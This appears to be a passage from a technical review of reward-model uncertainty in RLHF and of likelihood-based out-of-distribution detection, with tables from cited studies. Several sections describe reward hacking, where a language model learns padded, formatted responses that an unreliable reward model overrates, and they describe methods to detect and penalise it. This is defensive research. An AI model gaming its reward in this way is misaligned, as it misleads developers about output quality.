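Xu and colleagues tested whether a preference model's uncertainty can be used to decide when to consult a more expensive model. They trained their preference model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, on 6,766 pairs and used DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, which is accurate but slow because it reasons at length before it answers. They sent the judge pairs with u above a threshold. For comparison, they sent it the same number of randomly chosen pairs instead. The table shows accuracy when the judge received 42.5% of the pairs in RewardBench or 44.1% of those in RM-Bench, a harder benchmark that tests whether attractive formatting misleads the model.

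| Pairs | No judge | Most uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent | All pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, all | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RewardBench, safety | 89.4% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 91.1% |
| RM-Bench, all | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 59.5% | 83.5% | 76.8% | 95.7% |
| RM-Bench, safety | 91.2% | 92.7% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Across all of RewardBench, routing by uncertainty achieved most of the judge's advantage with fewer than half of the calls. Counting calls slightly overstates the benefit, because R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. But uncertainty routing also did better than random routing in the same amount of time, reaching 90.6% versus 89.1% in about 540 seconds.

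Random routing did better than uncertainty routing on RewardBench's safety pairs but worse on RM-Bench's. The judge was only 1.7 points more accurate than the preference model on the RewardBench safety pairs, so sending it a random 42.5% of them should add about 0.7 points. It actually added 2.2, making random routing more accurate than the judge alone, so luck probably played a part. Uncertainty routing gained 0.6 points, about what random selection should give. The judge may also have received fewer safety pairs under uncertainty routing, because the same threshold applied to every category. The large gains came from mathematics, coding and other subjects where the judge was much stronger, so they are weak evidence about a reward model that has to recognise harmful responses.

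Random routing is also an easy baseline to beat. A simpler rule would send the judge the pairs with the smallest margins. Xu and colleagues argue against using this kind of uncertainty because people may disagree about a close pair, in which case the judge can't settle it. The comparison with random routing doesn't test that argument.

They then used the combined system to train a language model. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses, and training made a response more likely if it beat the other three on average. When the judge declared a tie, the system set the difference between the two responses to zero, so that comparison made neither response more or less likely. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge received the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it received about as many random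 pairs. These differences are small, and with fewer judge calls, random routing gave win rates of 26.5% and 27.7%, below training without a judge. This suggests that results vary by a point or more for reasons unrelated to routing.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Benchmarks use a fixed set of responses, but in training and selection the responses depend on the scores. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. That response may be good, or the reward model may overrate it. A larger N makes it more likely that the set includes a very good response, but also a badly overrated one. If 16 responses are equally good and the scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the selected response is overrated by 1.8 on average. With 512 responses, the average rises to about 3.

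Score errors of equal size across all responses would only slow the improvement as N grows. Quality can fall if errors are larger on unusual responses. Suppose 99% of a model's responses are ordinary, with true quality that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and score errors of 0.5. The other 1% are unusual, with a true quality of −2 and score errors of 6.

- With 4 responses, there is only a 4% chance that any of them is odd, so the system almost always returns the best-looking ordinary response.
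- With 512 responses, about five are odd. The best-looking ordinary response scores about 3.4 and has a true quality of about 2.7. The best-looking odd response scores about 5 on average, so it often wins, and its true quality is −2.

Reinforcement learning goes further, because it changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more common. If the odd responses score well, the model produces more of them, and the reward model has to score more text unlike its training data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that as training on summaries continued, their reward models agreed less about how to rank the language model's outputs. Researchers call it *reward overoptimisation* or reward hacking when the score rises while true quality falls. The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The penalty limits the damage, but it doesn't depend on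 whether the scores are reliable, so it penalises improvements along with exploits.

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the risk with three options whose estimated rewards contain errors of different sizes. The worst option has the noisiest estimate, so it sometimes looks best. Shifting probability toward the highest estimates produced a worse result than choosing at random in 39% of simulations. When they restricted shifts toward the noisy option more strictly, this happened in 0.15%. They also prove that a policy restricted in this way is at most as likely as an ordinary one to end up worse than the original policy. But under the theorem's conditions, the cautious policy has no more room to change than the ordinary one, so part of its safety comes from changing less. In experiments with eighty training runs per method, the cautious method's main advantage was less variation in average reward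 between runs.

### Penalising, reweighting and dropping scores

In reinforcement learning, a reward model that abstained on a response would leave the language model's probability of producing it unchanged. Most methods in use do something slightly different, as an example in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows. A user asks for a brief, practical tip, and a language model writes four responses. The first is good and scores 8. The fourth is long, heavily formatted and full of buzzwords, and an unreliable reward model gives it 20.

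The training method, GRPO, calculates each response's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing by the standard deviation. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it's negative. The paper reports an average of 9 and advantages of −0.15 for the good response and 1.66 for the bad one. Scores of 5.4 and 2.6 for the other two fit these figures. Suppose the reward model's uncertainty, as a standard deviation, is 1 for the first three responses and 10 for the fourth.

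| Response | Score | Ordinary advantage | Reweighted | Fourth response dropped | Score minus twice the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (good) | 8.0 | −0.15 | −0.22 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| Second | 5.4 | −0.54 | −0.80 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Third | 2.6 | −0.97 | −1.42 | −1.24 | −0.79 |
| Fourth (padded) | 20.0 | 1.66 | 0.40 | – | −1.04 |

The reweighting column uses Pan and colleagues' formula, which estimates the real variation in scores by subtracting the average squared uncertainty from the group's variance. This gives s² = 18.2. The formula then computes each advantage with s as the standard deviation and multiplies it by s²/(s² + squared uncertainty), which is 0.95 for the first response and 0.15 for the fourth. This factor can shrink an advantage without changing its sign, and every score is still compared with the distorted average of 9. Training therefore still favours the padded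 response, though less strongly, and discourages the good one.

Dropping the fourth response before computing the average comes closest to abstention. The good response then gets a positive advantage, and the padded one doesn't directly affect training. Subtracting a penalty also corrects the order, but it teaches the model to avoid the uncertain response. That is desirable if unfamiliar responses are mostly exploits, but if some are unusually good, the model learns to avoid those too.

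The paper's abstract says its method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts ratings, and the paper leaves broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work. The results are still a useful test of abstention. On ratings of how severe the harm in a response is, the model's average error was 0.016 on the half of the test data where it was most certain, compared with 0.206 for an ordinary model on a random half. The test data came from the same source as the training data, and the researchers say the method may become less reliable if the language model's outputs shift a lot during training.

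Penalties come in several forms, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive from one formula. They treat the reward R of a response as uncertain and replace it with

−β log E[exp(−R/β)]

where E is the average over the possible rewards and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the plain average, and a β near zero gives the worst case. If R has a Gaussian distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is a common penalty for ensembles.

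The shortcut can fail badly when the distribution isn't Gaussian. For example, if eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2, the average is 1.2.

| β | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |

In the last row, the shortcut gives a score far below what any of the ten models gave. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five models, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. The paper is purely theoretical, and its formula, like any ensemble method, misses errors that all the models share. If all ten models overrate a response by the same amount, the variance is zero and so is the penalty.

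A penalty based on novelty can catch such a response if it looks unusual. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on a language model's answers to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it learned from, so its squared error serves as a novelty score. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's reward and picks the highest-scoring of N answers. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct with N = 512.

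| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% for a smaller N and then fell, and on the reasoning tasks in BBH-Hard it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The penalty prevented most of this decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BBH-Hard. But the method in the last row, which ignores the reward and picks the answer whose activations are easiest to predict, worked best on two of the three tests. On those tests, using the reward model at N = 512 made results worse, even with the penalty. Picking the most typical answer suits problems with one correct solution that the model often finds. It would probably work less well for requests where the best response is unusual.

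The novelty score worked better when it used features the reward model had learned. The best GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 was 81.0% when the small network predicted those features, and 74.9% when it predicted the outputs of a random network. Unlike the reward, the prediction error has a fixed zero, so a developer could have the system abstain whenever the errors for all N answers exceed some threshold. The experiments did not test this, since they always returned an answer.

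In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) apply a novelty score during reinforcement learning. They train the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between the model's internal representation of a response and its representations of responses written before reinforcement learning began. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were clear outliers, and penalising the distance improved the trained models. They prove that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic reward in the reward model's internal space.

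They also track the share of responses that are farther away than 99% of the original model's responses should be. If this share rises well above 1%, the developer can stop training. The calculation assumes the original responses follow a Gaussian distribution. It can't detect exploits that were already common before training, such as padding, because those responses are part of the reference group.

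*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents after discounting rewards when value estimates or annotators disagree. The tests used much simpler settings, grid worlds and simulated robots with synthetic annotators. The method also assumes that larger reward errors come with greater uncertainty. The long, unhelpful reply that every member of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble scored highly is a counterexample.

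## Why do generative models give unfamiliar data high likelihood?

Miao and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to spot reward hacking. This amounts to fitting a Gaussian distribution to familiar responses and flagging new responses that have low density under it. Real data are rarely Gaussian, so a more flexible model of the training data ought to give a better novelty score. Generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, are the obvious candidates. Many can compute a *likelihood* for any input, which is the probability or probability density they assign to it.

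In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop proposed using a density model to detect inputs unlike the training data. He was interested in neural networks for routine industrial use, and tested the method on one that monitors oil flow in pipelines. The developer fits a density p to the training inputs and rejects a new input x if p(x) is at or below a threshold λ. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020), Le Lan and Dinh explain that λ can be chosen so that the accepted region contains a set share of the probability, such as 95%. For a chat guard, the developer would fit a separate density model to the guard's training conversations, and the guard would abstain on any text whose density was at or below the threshold. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) still describes density modelling as a foundational strategy.

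Using low likelihood to detect unfamiliar data is appealing because a density has to integrate to 1. A model that raises the density of its training data must lower it elsewhere, though not necessarily on the unfamiliar inputs the developer cares about.

### House numbers under a model of photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea on three kinds of image model. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder generates images from a shorter hidden code, and its likelihoods are approximate. A *normalizing flow*, such as Glow or RealNVP, passes the image through a series of invertible layers to get a vector z, which should look like Gaussian noise. Its log-likelihood is exact:

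log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

where p_Z is the Gaussian density and the second term, the *volume term*, measures how much the layers stretch the space around x.

The table shows the average results for two Glow models in *bits per dimension*, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. Lower numbers mean higher likelihood. One model was trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey images of clothing, and the other on CIFAR-10 photographs. The unfamiliar images were MNIST's handwritten digits for the clothing model and SVHN's house numbers for the photograph model.

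| Images | Model of clothing | Model of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2.90 | 3.39 |
| Test images of the same kind | 2.96 | 3.46 |
| Unfamiliar images | 1.83 | 2.39 |
| A single flat shade | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Random noise | 8.69 | 15.77 |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images a much higher likelihood than their training images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference between 3.46 and 2.39 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. This makes the density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high. Bishop's rule would reject random noise but accept nearly every image of a house number.

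The PixelCNN and the autoencoder also gave the unfamiliar data higher likelihood on both pairs of datasets. Glow gave house numbers higher likelihood than the celebrity faces of CelebA after training on those faces, and much higher likelihood than ImageNet photographs after training on ImageNet. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained Glow models changed almost nothing. Stopping the training early wouldn't have helped either, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout. Choi and Jang independently found the same problem with Glow on CIFAR-10, and two other groups working at the same time reported that PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, couldn't detect outliers reliably.

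But the failure usually occurs in only one direction. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) measured how well low likelihood under RealNVP identified unfamiliar images.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.06 |
| CelebA faces | House numbers | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.11 |
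| CIFAR-10 photographs | CelebA faces | 0.56 |
| CelebA faces | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.68 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.98 |
| House numbers | CelebA faces | 0.99 |
| Handwritten digits | Fashion-MNIST clothing | above 0.99 |

An AUROC of 0.06 means that in 94% of pairs, the house number had a higher likelihood than the familiar image. Reversing the rule to reject high likelihoods would catch those house numbers, but it would also accept random noise and fail for a model trained on house numbers. In general, likelihood works when the training images are simpler than the unfamiliar ones and fails when the training images are more complex.

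Newer types of model still have this problem. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, tested diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. One trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.06 on house numbers. Some energy-based models, which learn an unnormalised score for each input, do better. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) confirms that certain ones rank the outliers lower, but adds that their densities can be inaccurate away from the training data.

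### Less variable images

A simple Gaussian can also assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to its own samples. Under a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the log density of a value x is −x²/2 plus a constant. The −x²/2 term averages −0.5 for values drawn from that Gaussian, but −0.125 for values with the same mean and a variance of 0.25. The less variable data therefore have an average log density 0.375 nats higher per dimension (a nat is 1.44 bits), or 1,152 nats higher over 3,072 dimensions.

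Nalisnick and colleagues argue that house numbers relate to CIFAR-10 photographs in much this way, with roughly the same average pixel values and less variation around them. To analyse this, they approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic around the shared mean. The average advantage of the unfamiliar data is then

½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p)]

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood at the mean, Σ_q is the covariance of the unfamiliar data and Σ_p that of the training data. If the log-likelihood curves downward and the unfamiliar data vary less, the result is positive.

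They worked this out for a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. In the ordinary model, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term more than made up for it. Fixing the volume term could have cured the problem, but house numbers still came out ahead. For this version, the predicted advantage is

(12.3a₁² + 6.5a₂² + 14.5a₃²) / (2σ²)

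The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over the image. The values a₁, a₂ and a₃ depend on the model's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian for z. Since a₁, a₂ and a₃ are squared, no choice of weights can give SVHN a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10. That fits the results from the five-model average and from the different stages of training.

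Two other observations support the explanation. ImageNet varies more than CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, and a model trained on ImageNet gave all three a higher likelihood than ImageNet, with the highest going to SVHN, the least variable. Moving an image's pixels toward mid-grey also raised its likelihood. But the quadratic is a crude approximation that is accurate only near the mean, and the result that holds for all weights applies only to flows with a constant volume term.

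### High density, almost no probability

None of these models generates images of house numbers, even though they all assign them higher likelihood than photographs. This is possible because the most probable single outcome can still be very rare. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it comes up about once in 38,000 tries. Each sequence with exactly ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, with a combined probability of 13%.

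The *typical set* is the region where nearly all samples from a distribution fall. Formally, it contains the inputs for which

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

where H is the distribution's *entropy*, the average of −log p(x) over its own samples, and ε is a small tolerance. (The full definition averages over a sequence of inputs.) For a Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, the typical set is a thin shell about 55 units from the origin, which is the square root of 3,072. The origin has the highest density, exceeding that of a typical sample by about 1,536 nats, yet samples almost never fall near it because the region around it has so little volume. The data with variance 0.25 in the earlier example lie about 28 units from the origin, well inside the shell.

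*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that image models behave similarly. Its Fashion-MNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tried, but never generated one. Bishop and later researchers who put a threshold on density rejected only inputs whose density was too low. If the typical-set explanation is right, a detector should also reject inputs whose density is too high.

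Kirichenko and colleagues point out that this would still miss unfamiliar data whose likelihoods happen to match those of the training data. The explanation also doesn't account for why a model of photographs should assign high density to house numbers in particular, which depends on what the model learns.

### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues studied the layers inside flows. Each layer leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to predict the others. It subtracts the prediction and multiplies the remaining error by eˢ, where a network outputs s. A larger s raises the volume term but also pushes the result away from zero, which lowers the Gaussian term. A large s therefore increases the overall likelihood only when the prediction is accurate. Leaving out constants, the best s adds about 1.8 nats to the log-likelihood if a pixel's error is 0.1, and about 4.1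 if the error is 0.01.

In the standard design, changed and unchanged pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so the easiest way to predict a pixel is to copy its neighbours. Copying works on almost any picture, and works best on large patches of a single colour, which simple images such as house numbers often contain. In plots of its predictions, a model trained on clothing did as well on handwritten digits as on clothes.

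The researchers then made copying harder by having each layer predict one half of the image from the other. The model, trained only on images of clothing, could still reconstruct half of a digit because an earlier layer had stored information about that half in the other, and a later layer used it.

Giving the prediction networks a narrow middle layer largely prevented both tricks. The clothing model then gave clothes a higher likelihood than digits. A model of faces also improved, but it still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. The images and their pixel variances were the same in all these experiments, so variance alone can't determine which set gets the higher likelihood.

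*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) tests this more directly by comparing a full PixelCNN with a local model that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. The local model's samples have consistent textures but show no recognisable objects. The table gives bits per dimension.

| Trained on | Tested on | Full model | Local model |
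|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| | House numbers | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| | CelebA faces | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| | Handwritten digits | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| | Handwritten Japanese characters | 2.48 | 2.44 |

Learning about larger structures in photographs raises the full model's likelihood on them by 0.13 bits per dimension over the local model, or about 400 bits per image. House numbers get a higher likelihood than photographs by 0.99 bits per dimension, or about 3,000 bits per image, and the local model does just as well on them as the full model. So most of an image's likelihood reflects how easy its texture is to predict, and the part that depends on what the image shows is too small to change which dataset gets the higher likelihood. This is strong evidence for the local-feature explanation,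 at least for PixelCNN.

### Entropy

Some data are easier to predict than others under any model, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, separate this effect from how well the model fits. If Q is the distribution of the test data and p is the model, then

average log p(x) over Q = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q)

The *KL divergence*, KL(Q‖p), is how much log-likelihood the model loses on average compared with a perfect model of Q. The entropy H(Q) depends only on the data. Unfamiliar data with low enough entropy can therefore have a higher average log-likelihood than the training data, even if the model fits them much worse.

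A Glow model trained on photographs needed 2.39 bits per dimension to encode images of house numbers, while one trained on house numbers needed 2.06. No model can average fewer bits than the entropy of the data, so the entropy of the house numbers is at most 2.06. The KL divergence from the house-number distribution to the photograph model is therefore at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. This mismatch is large, but the photograph model still gives house numbers high likelihood because they are much more predictable than photographs. Scores that divide one model's likelihood by another's remove this effect on average, because the entropy cancels out.

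A few extreme images could cause a difference in averages, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound the share of pairs in which the unfamiliar image gets the higher likelihood. If the average gap between a random house number and a random photograph is five times its standard deviation, this happens in at least 96% of pairs.

Their paper has no experiments, and they concede that entropy may not be the only cause. If photographs and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of photographs gives every house number a density of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, so no difference in entropy can offset it. Real models give house numbers finite log-likelihoods, which suggests they fit the photographs imperfectly.

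### Errors that training barely penalises

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) consider this imperfect fit the most plausible cause. The typical-set explanation requires that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 could produce house numbers, though very rarely. They find this implausible because nobody would expect a set of animal and vehicle images to include a house number, however large it grew. If house numbers have zero density under the true distribution, Bishop's rule would catch all of them when used with a perfect model.

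They also show that if the two distributions overlap, no detector can be perfect, because some inputs could have come from either. A wrong model can then even detect unfamiliar inputs better than the true density does. The best detector ranks inputs by the density ratio described earlier, and the wrong model's ranking may happen to be closer to that.

A tiny error is enough to produce the observed failure. Suppose a model almost always uses the Glow trained on photographs, but with a probability of one in a billion uses the Glow trained on house numbers. The photographs' log-likelihood would fall by about a billionth of a bit per image, far too little to detect in training or testing. House numbers would lose only 30 bits per image, or 0.01 bits per dimension, compared with the model trained on them. They would score about 2.07 bits per dimension, a much higher likelihood than the photographs'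 3.46, even though only about one in a billion generated images would be a house number.

Kirichenko and colleagues proved a more general version of this point. For any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, there is another density with the same values on all the training images and arbitrarily high values on the unfamiliar ones. Maximising the likelihood of the training data can't favour either density, so which one training finds depends on the model's design. The flows they tested could tell the datasets apart when trained to do so. A flow rewarded for giving photographs high likelihood and house numbers low likelihood did both. But it still gave celebrity faces about the same likelihood as photographs, so training it to give one kind of unfamiliar image low likelihood didn't make it do the same for another.

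Kamkari and colleagues object to attributing the high likelihoods to poor fit, because their flows and diffusion models also gave unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than images the models had generated. A model fits its own samples perfectly by definition, so estimation error can't explain that result. The result shows that a perfect fit isn't enough when the distributions overlap, which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath accept, but estimation error may still be why the house numbers had a positive density at all.

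### Fewer directions of variation

Kamkari and colleagues use *local intrinsic dimension* to explain how a region can have a high density but almost no probability. Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which data vary around a point. For example, a circle drawn on paper has a local intrinsic dimension of 1, although each point has two coordinates. Simple images tend to have a lower local intrinsic dimension than complex ones.

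They illustrate the idea with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar data vary with a standard deviation of σ in two directions and the unfamiliar data in only one. In every other direction, the standard deviation is a tiny ε. If the unfamiliar component has a small probability δ, its density relative to the familiar one, each measured at its centre, is about

δ × σ/ε

With δ = 0.001, σ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the unfamiliar centre has ten times the density, although only one sample in a thousand comes from there. Each additional missing direction multiplies the ratio by σ/ε, which is 10,000 here. With many missing directions, the density can therefore still be higher even if the probability is far smaller.

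This also explains why the failure mostly occurs when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images. If unfamiliar images vary in more directions than the training images, a high density over all of them would add up to a substantial probability, and the model would generate such images. The model can give simpler images a high density without generating them. The main evidence is that house numbers and digits had high likelihoods but low estimated dimensions in models of more complex images, and that a detector using both likelihood and estimated dimension did much better than one using likelihood alone.

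The geometry shows that such a mistake is possible but doesn't explain why a model would make it on house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues explain that using the local features that Kirichenko and colleagues found. The two explanations are compatible. Learning to predict pixels from their neighbours raises the density of all smooth images, and the simplest of them take up so little volume that they never appear among the samples. Researchers disagree about whether a perfect density model would solve the problem.

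### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that it wouldn't, because densities depend on how one chooses to represent the data. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, whether something is an anomaly shouldn't depend on the coordinates used to describe it. An image carries the same information as a bitmap or in any other format that one can convert back exactly. But if z = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates, the density becomes

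p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Stretching a region lowers its density and compressing it raises the density, although the data stay the same.

For example, suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. Recording x² or x⁴ instead loses no information, but Bishop's rule gives different answers for x, x² and x⁴.

| Recorded value | Density where x = 0.1 | Density where x = 0.9 | The 5% of data with the lowest density |
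|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | x below 0.22 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | no such group |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | x above 0.97 |

In this example x² is the *cumulative distribution function*, which gives the probability of a value no larger than x. Applying a variable's cumulative distribution function to it always makes the density equal to 1 everywhere, so no density threshold can separate some points from others. In higher dimensions, transforming each coordinate in turn, using its distribution given the earlier coordinates, has the same effect. Typical sets don't avoid the problem, because every point is then equally typical.

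Le Lan and Dinh also prove that an invertible map can give the points almost any chosen density by stretching a single coordinate. Another of their maps leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a normal point and an anomaly. So even a model that turns all data into a standard Gaussian, as flows try to do, doesn't determine which points are anomalies.

One example in the paper uses ordinary pixel colours. Almost all the pixels in an image are nearly black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is one shade of dark grey. (The printed formula makes white much rarer, but the densities stated in the paper match one in a thousand.) A person would pick out the white pixels. But the black pixels are spread over a range of colours with a thousand times the volume of the white range, so black and white have the same density. Only the dark grey has a lower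 density, so a perfect density model would flag only those pixels, even though they look almost the same as the black ones.

### Are some representations better than others?

One can reply that nobody records data in coordinates designed to mislead, and that some representations are better motivated than others. Experiments support this. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on image embeddings from a network that had learned to recognise objects. The AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.06 to above 0.99 for the flow trained on faces, and from 0.06 to a still mediocre 0.73 for the flow trained on CIFAR-10. The embeddings had 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the original images, so the improvement can't be due only to having fewer dimensions.

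Le Lan and Dinh respond that even meaningful features can be stretched to produce any ranking by density, so a good representation must come from prior knowledge about which anomalies matter. They make that knowledge explicit by dividing the data's density by the density of a *background distribution*, which describes where anomalies might come from. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Bishop's rule is the special case in which the background is uniform. In the example above, someone who thresholds the density of x assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over x, and someone who thresholds the density of x⁴ assumes they are spread evenly over x⁴.

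For images, a uniform background means random pixels. Glow's density distinguishes photographs from random noise very clearly, so the rule works for the anomalies that this background implies. House numbers aren't anomalies of that kind, because they look nothing like noise. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion and argues that the ratio is the principled method rather than a workaround for a paradox.

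But changing the coordinates can't turn a density of zero into a positive one. Le Lan and Dinh's proofs assume that the true density is positive everywhere, but Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath deny that the density of photographs is positive at house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh answer that the slightest Gaussian noise in the images would make every density positive. It would, but these densities can be extremely small. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level and each pixel value in a house number differs by 20 levels from the one in the nearest photograph. The log density at the house number would then be about 614,000 nats lower than at that photograph. A perfect model of ordinary pixel values would still reject the house number, so estimation error is the better explanation for this failure.

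The argument about coordinates matters more when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, as they probably do for a guard. Ordinary chat conversations include a few polite questions about gambling, so a perfect model of a guard's training data would give such questions a positive probability, and their rank could depend on the representation. None of these experiments included a guard or a reward model, and the change-of-variables formula doesn't apply directly to text, which is discrete. But Le Lan and Dinh note that choices about how to divide or standardise text have a similar effect. For example, a model that ignores capital letters adds the probabilities of "Poker" and "poker", so the word may rank above another that is always written in lower case.

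## Can likelihood-based detection be repaired?

Le Lan and Dinh recommend dividing an input's density by a background density, which the developer must supply. Several repairs supply it in different ways. Others add a second measurement of the input, change the generative model, or replace likelihood with another score. Researchers developed nearly all of these repairs on images, and none of the image tests below included a guard or a reward model.

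### Dividing by a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat each input as a mixture of background, such as the black area around a handwritten digit, and meaningful content. Under their model of clothing images, an image's likelihood correlated at 0.85 with its share of black pixels. To cancel the background's contribution, they train a second model on damaged copies of the training data and compute

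log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the second model. A low score marks the input as unfamiliar. To damage a copy, they replace a random share of its values, usually 10% to 20%, which is meant to destroy the content but leave the background statistics. If both models predict the background equally well, its terms cancel.

With this score, the AUROC rose from 0.09 to 0.99 for detecting digits, and from 0.10 to 0.93 for detecting house numbers under a model of CIFAR-10 photographs. Besides a second model, the method needs some sample outliers so that the developer can tune the amount of damage. Ren and colleagues used different outliers for tuning than for testing, and report that simulated ones can also work.

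The gain was smaller on DNA, the closest of their tests to text. A network learned to predict each letter of a sequence from the letters before it, as a language model does with words. The researchers trained it on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The AUROC was 0.63 for likelihood and 0.76 for the ratio. Even with the ratio, a threshold that caught 80% of the sequences from new bacteria would have flagged 47% of those from known ones.

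Zhang and colleagues avoid damaged data by using their local PixelCNN, which uses only nearby pixels, as the background model. They score an image by how much its likelihood rises when the model can also use distant pixels. Based on the averages in the previous section, this gain is largest for CIFAR-10 photographs, tiny for faces and zero for house numbers. The score detected faces with an AUROC of 0.95 and house numbers with an AUROC of 0.97. This method needs a second model but no outliers.

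### Subtracting the compressed size

An ordinary file compressor can also serve as the background model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compute

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the size of the losslessly compressed image and both terms are in bits per dimension. Higher values mean less familiar. A compressor that needs L bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of 2 to the power −L, so S is a likelihood ratio too.

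The correction targets the effect of complexity on likelihood. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was −0.90 or stronger across twelve datasets. Serrà and colleagues also made images of random noise simpler by averaging the noise over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood kept rising.

Zhang and colleagues report the averages needed for a worked example. The model is a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10, and the compressor is FLIF.

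| Images | Bits needed by the model | Bits needed by the compressor | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.12 | 4.19 | −1.07 |
| House numbers | 2.13 | 2.93 | −0.80 |
| Faces | 3.33 | 4.44 | −1.11 |

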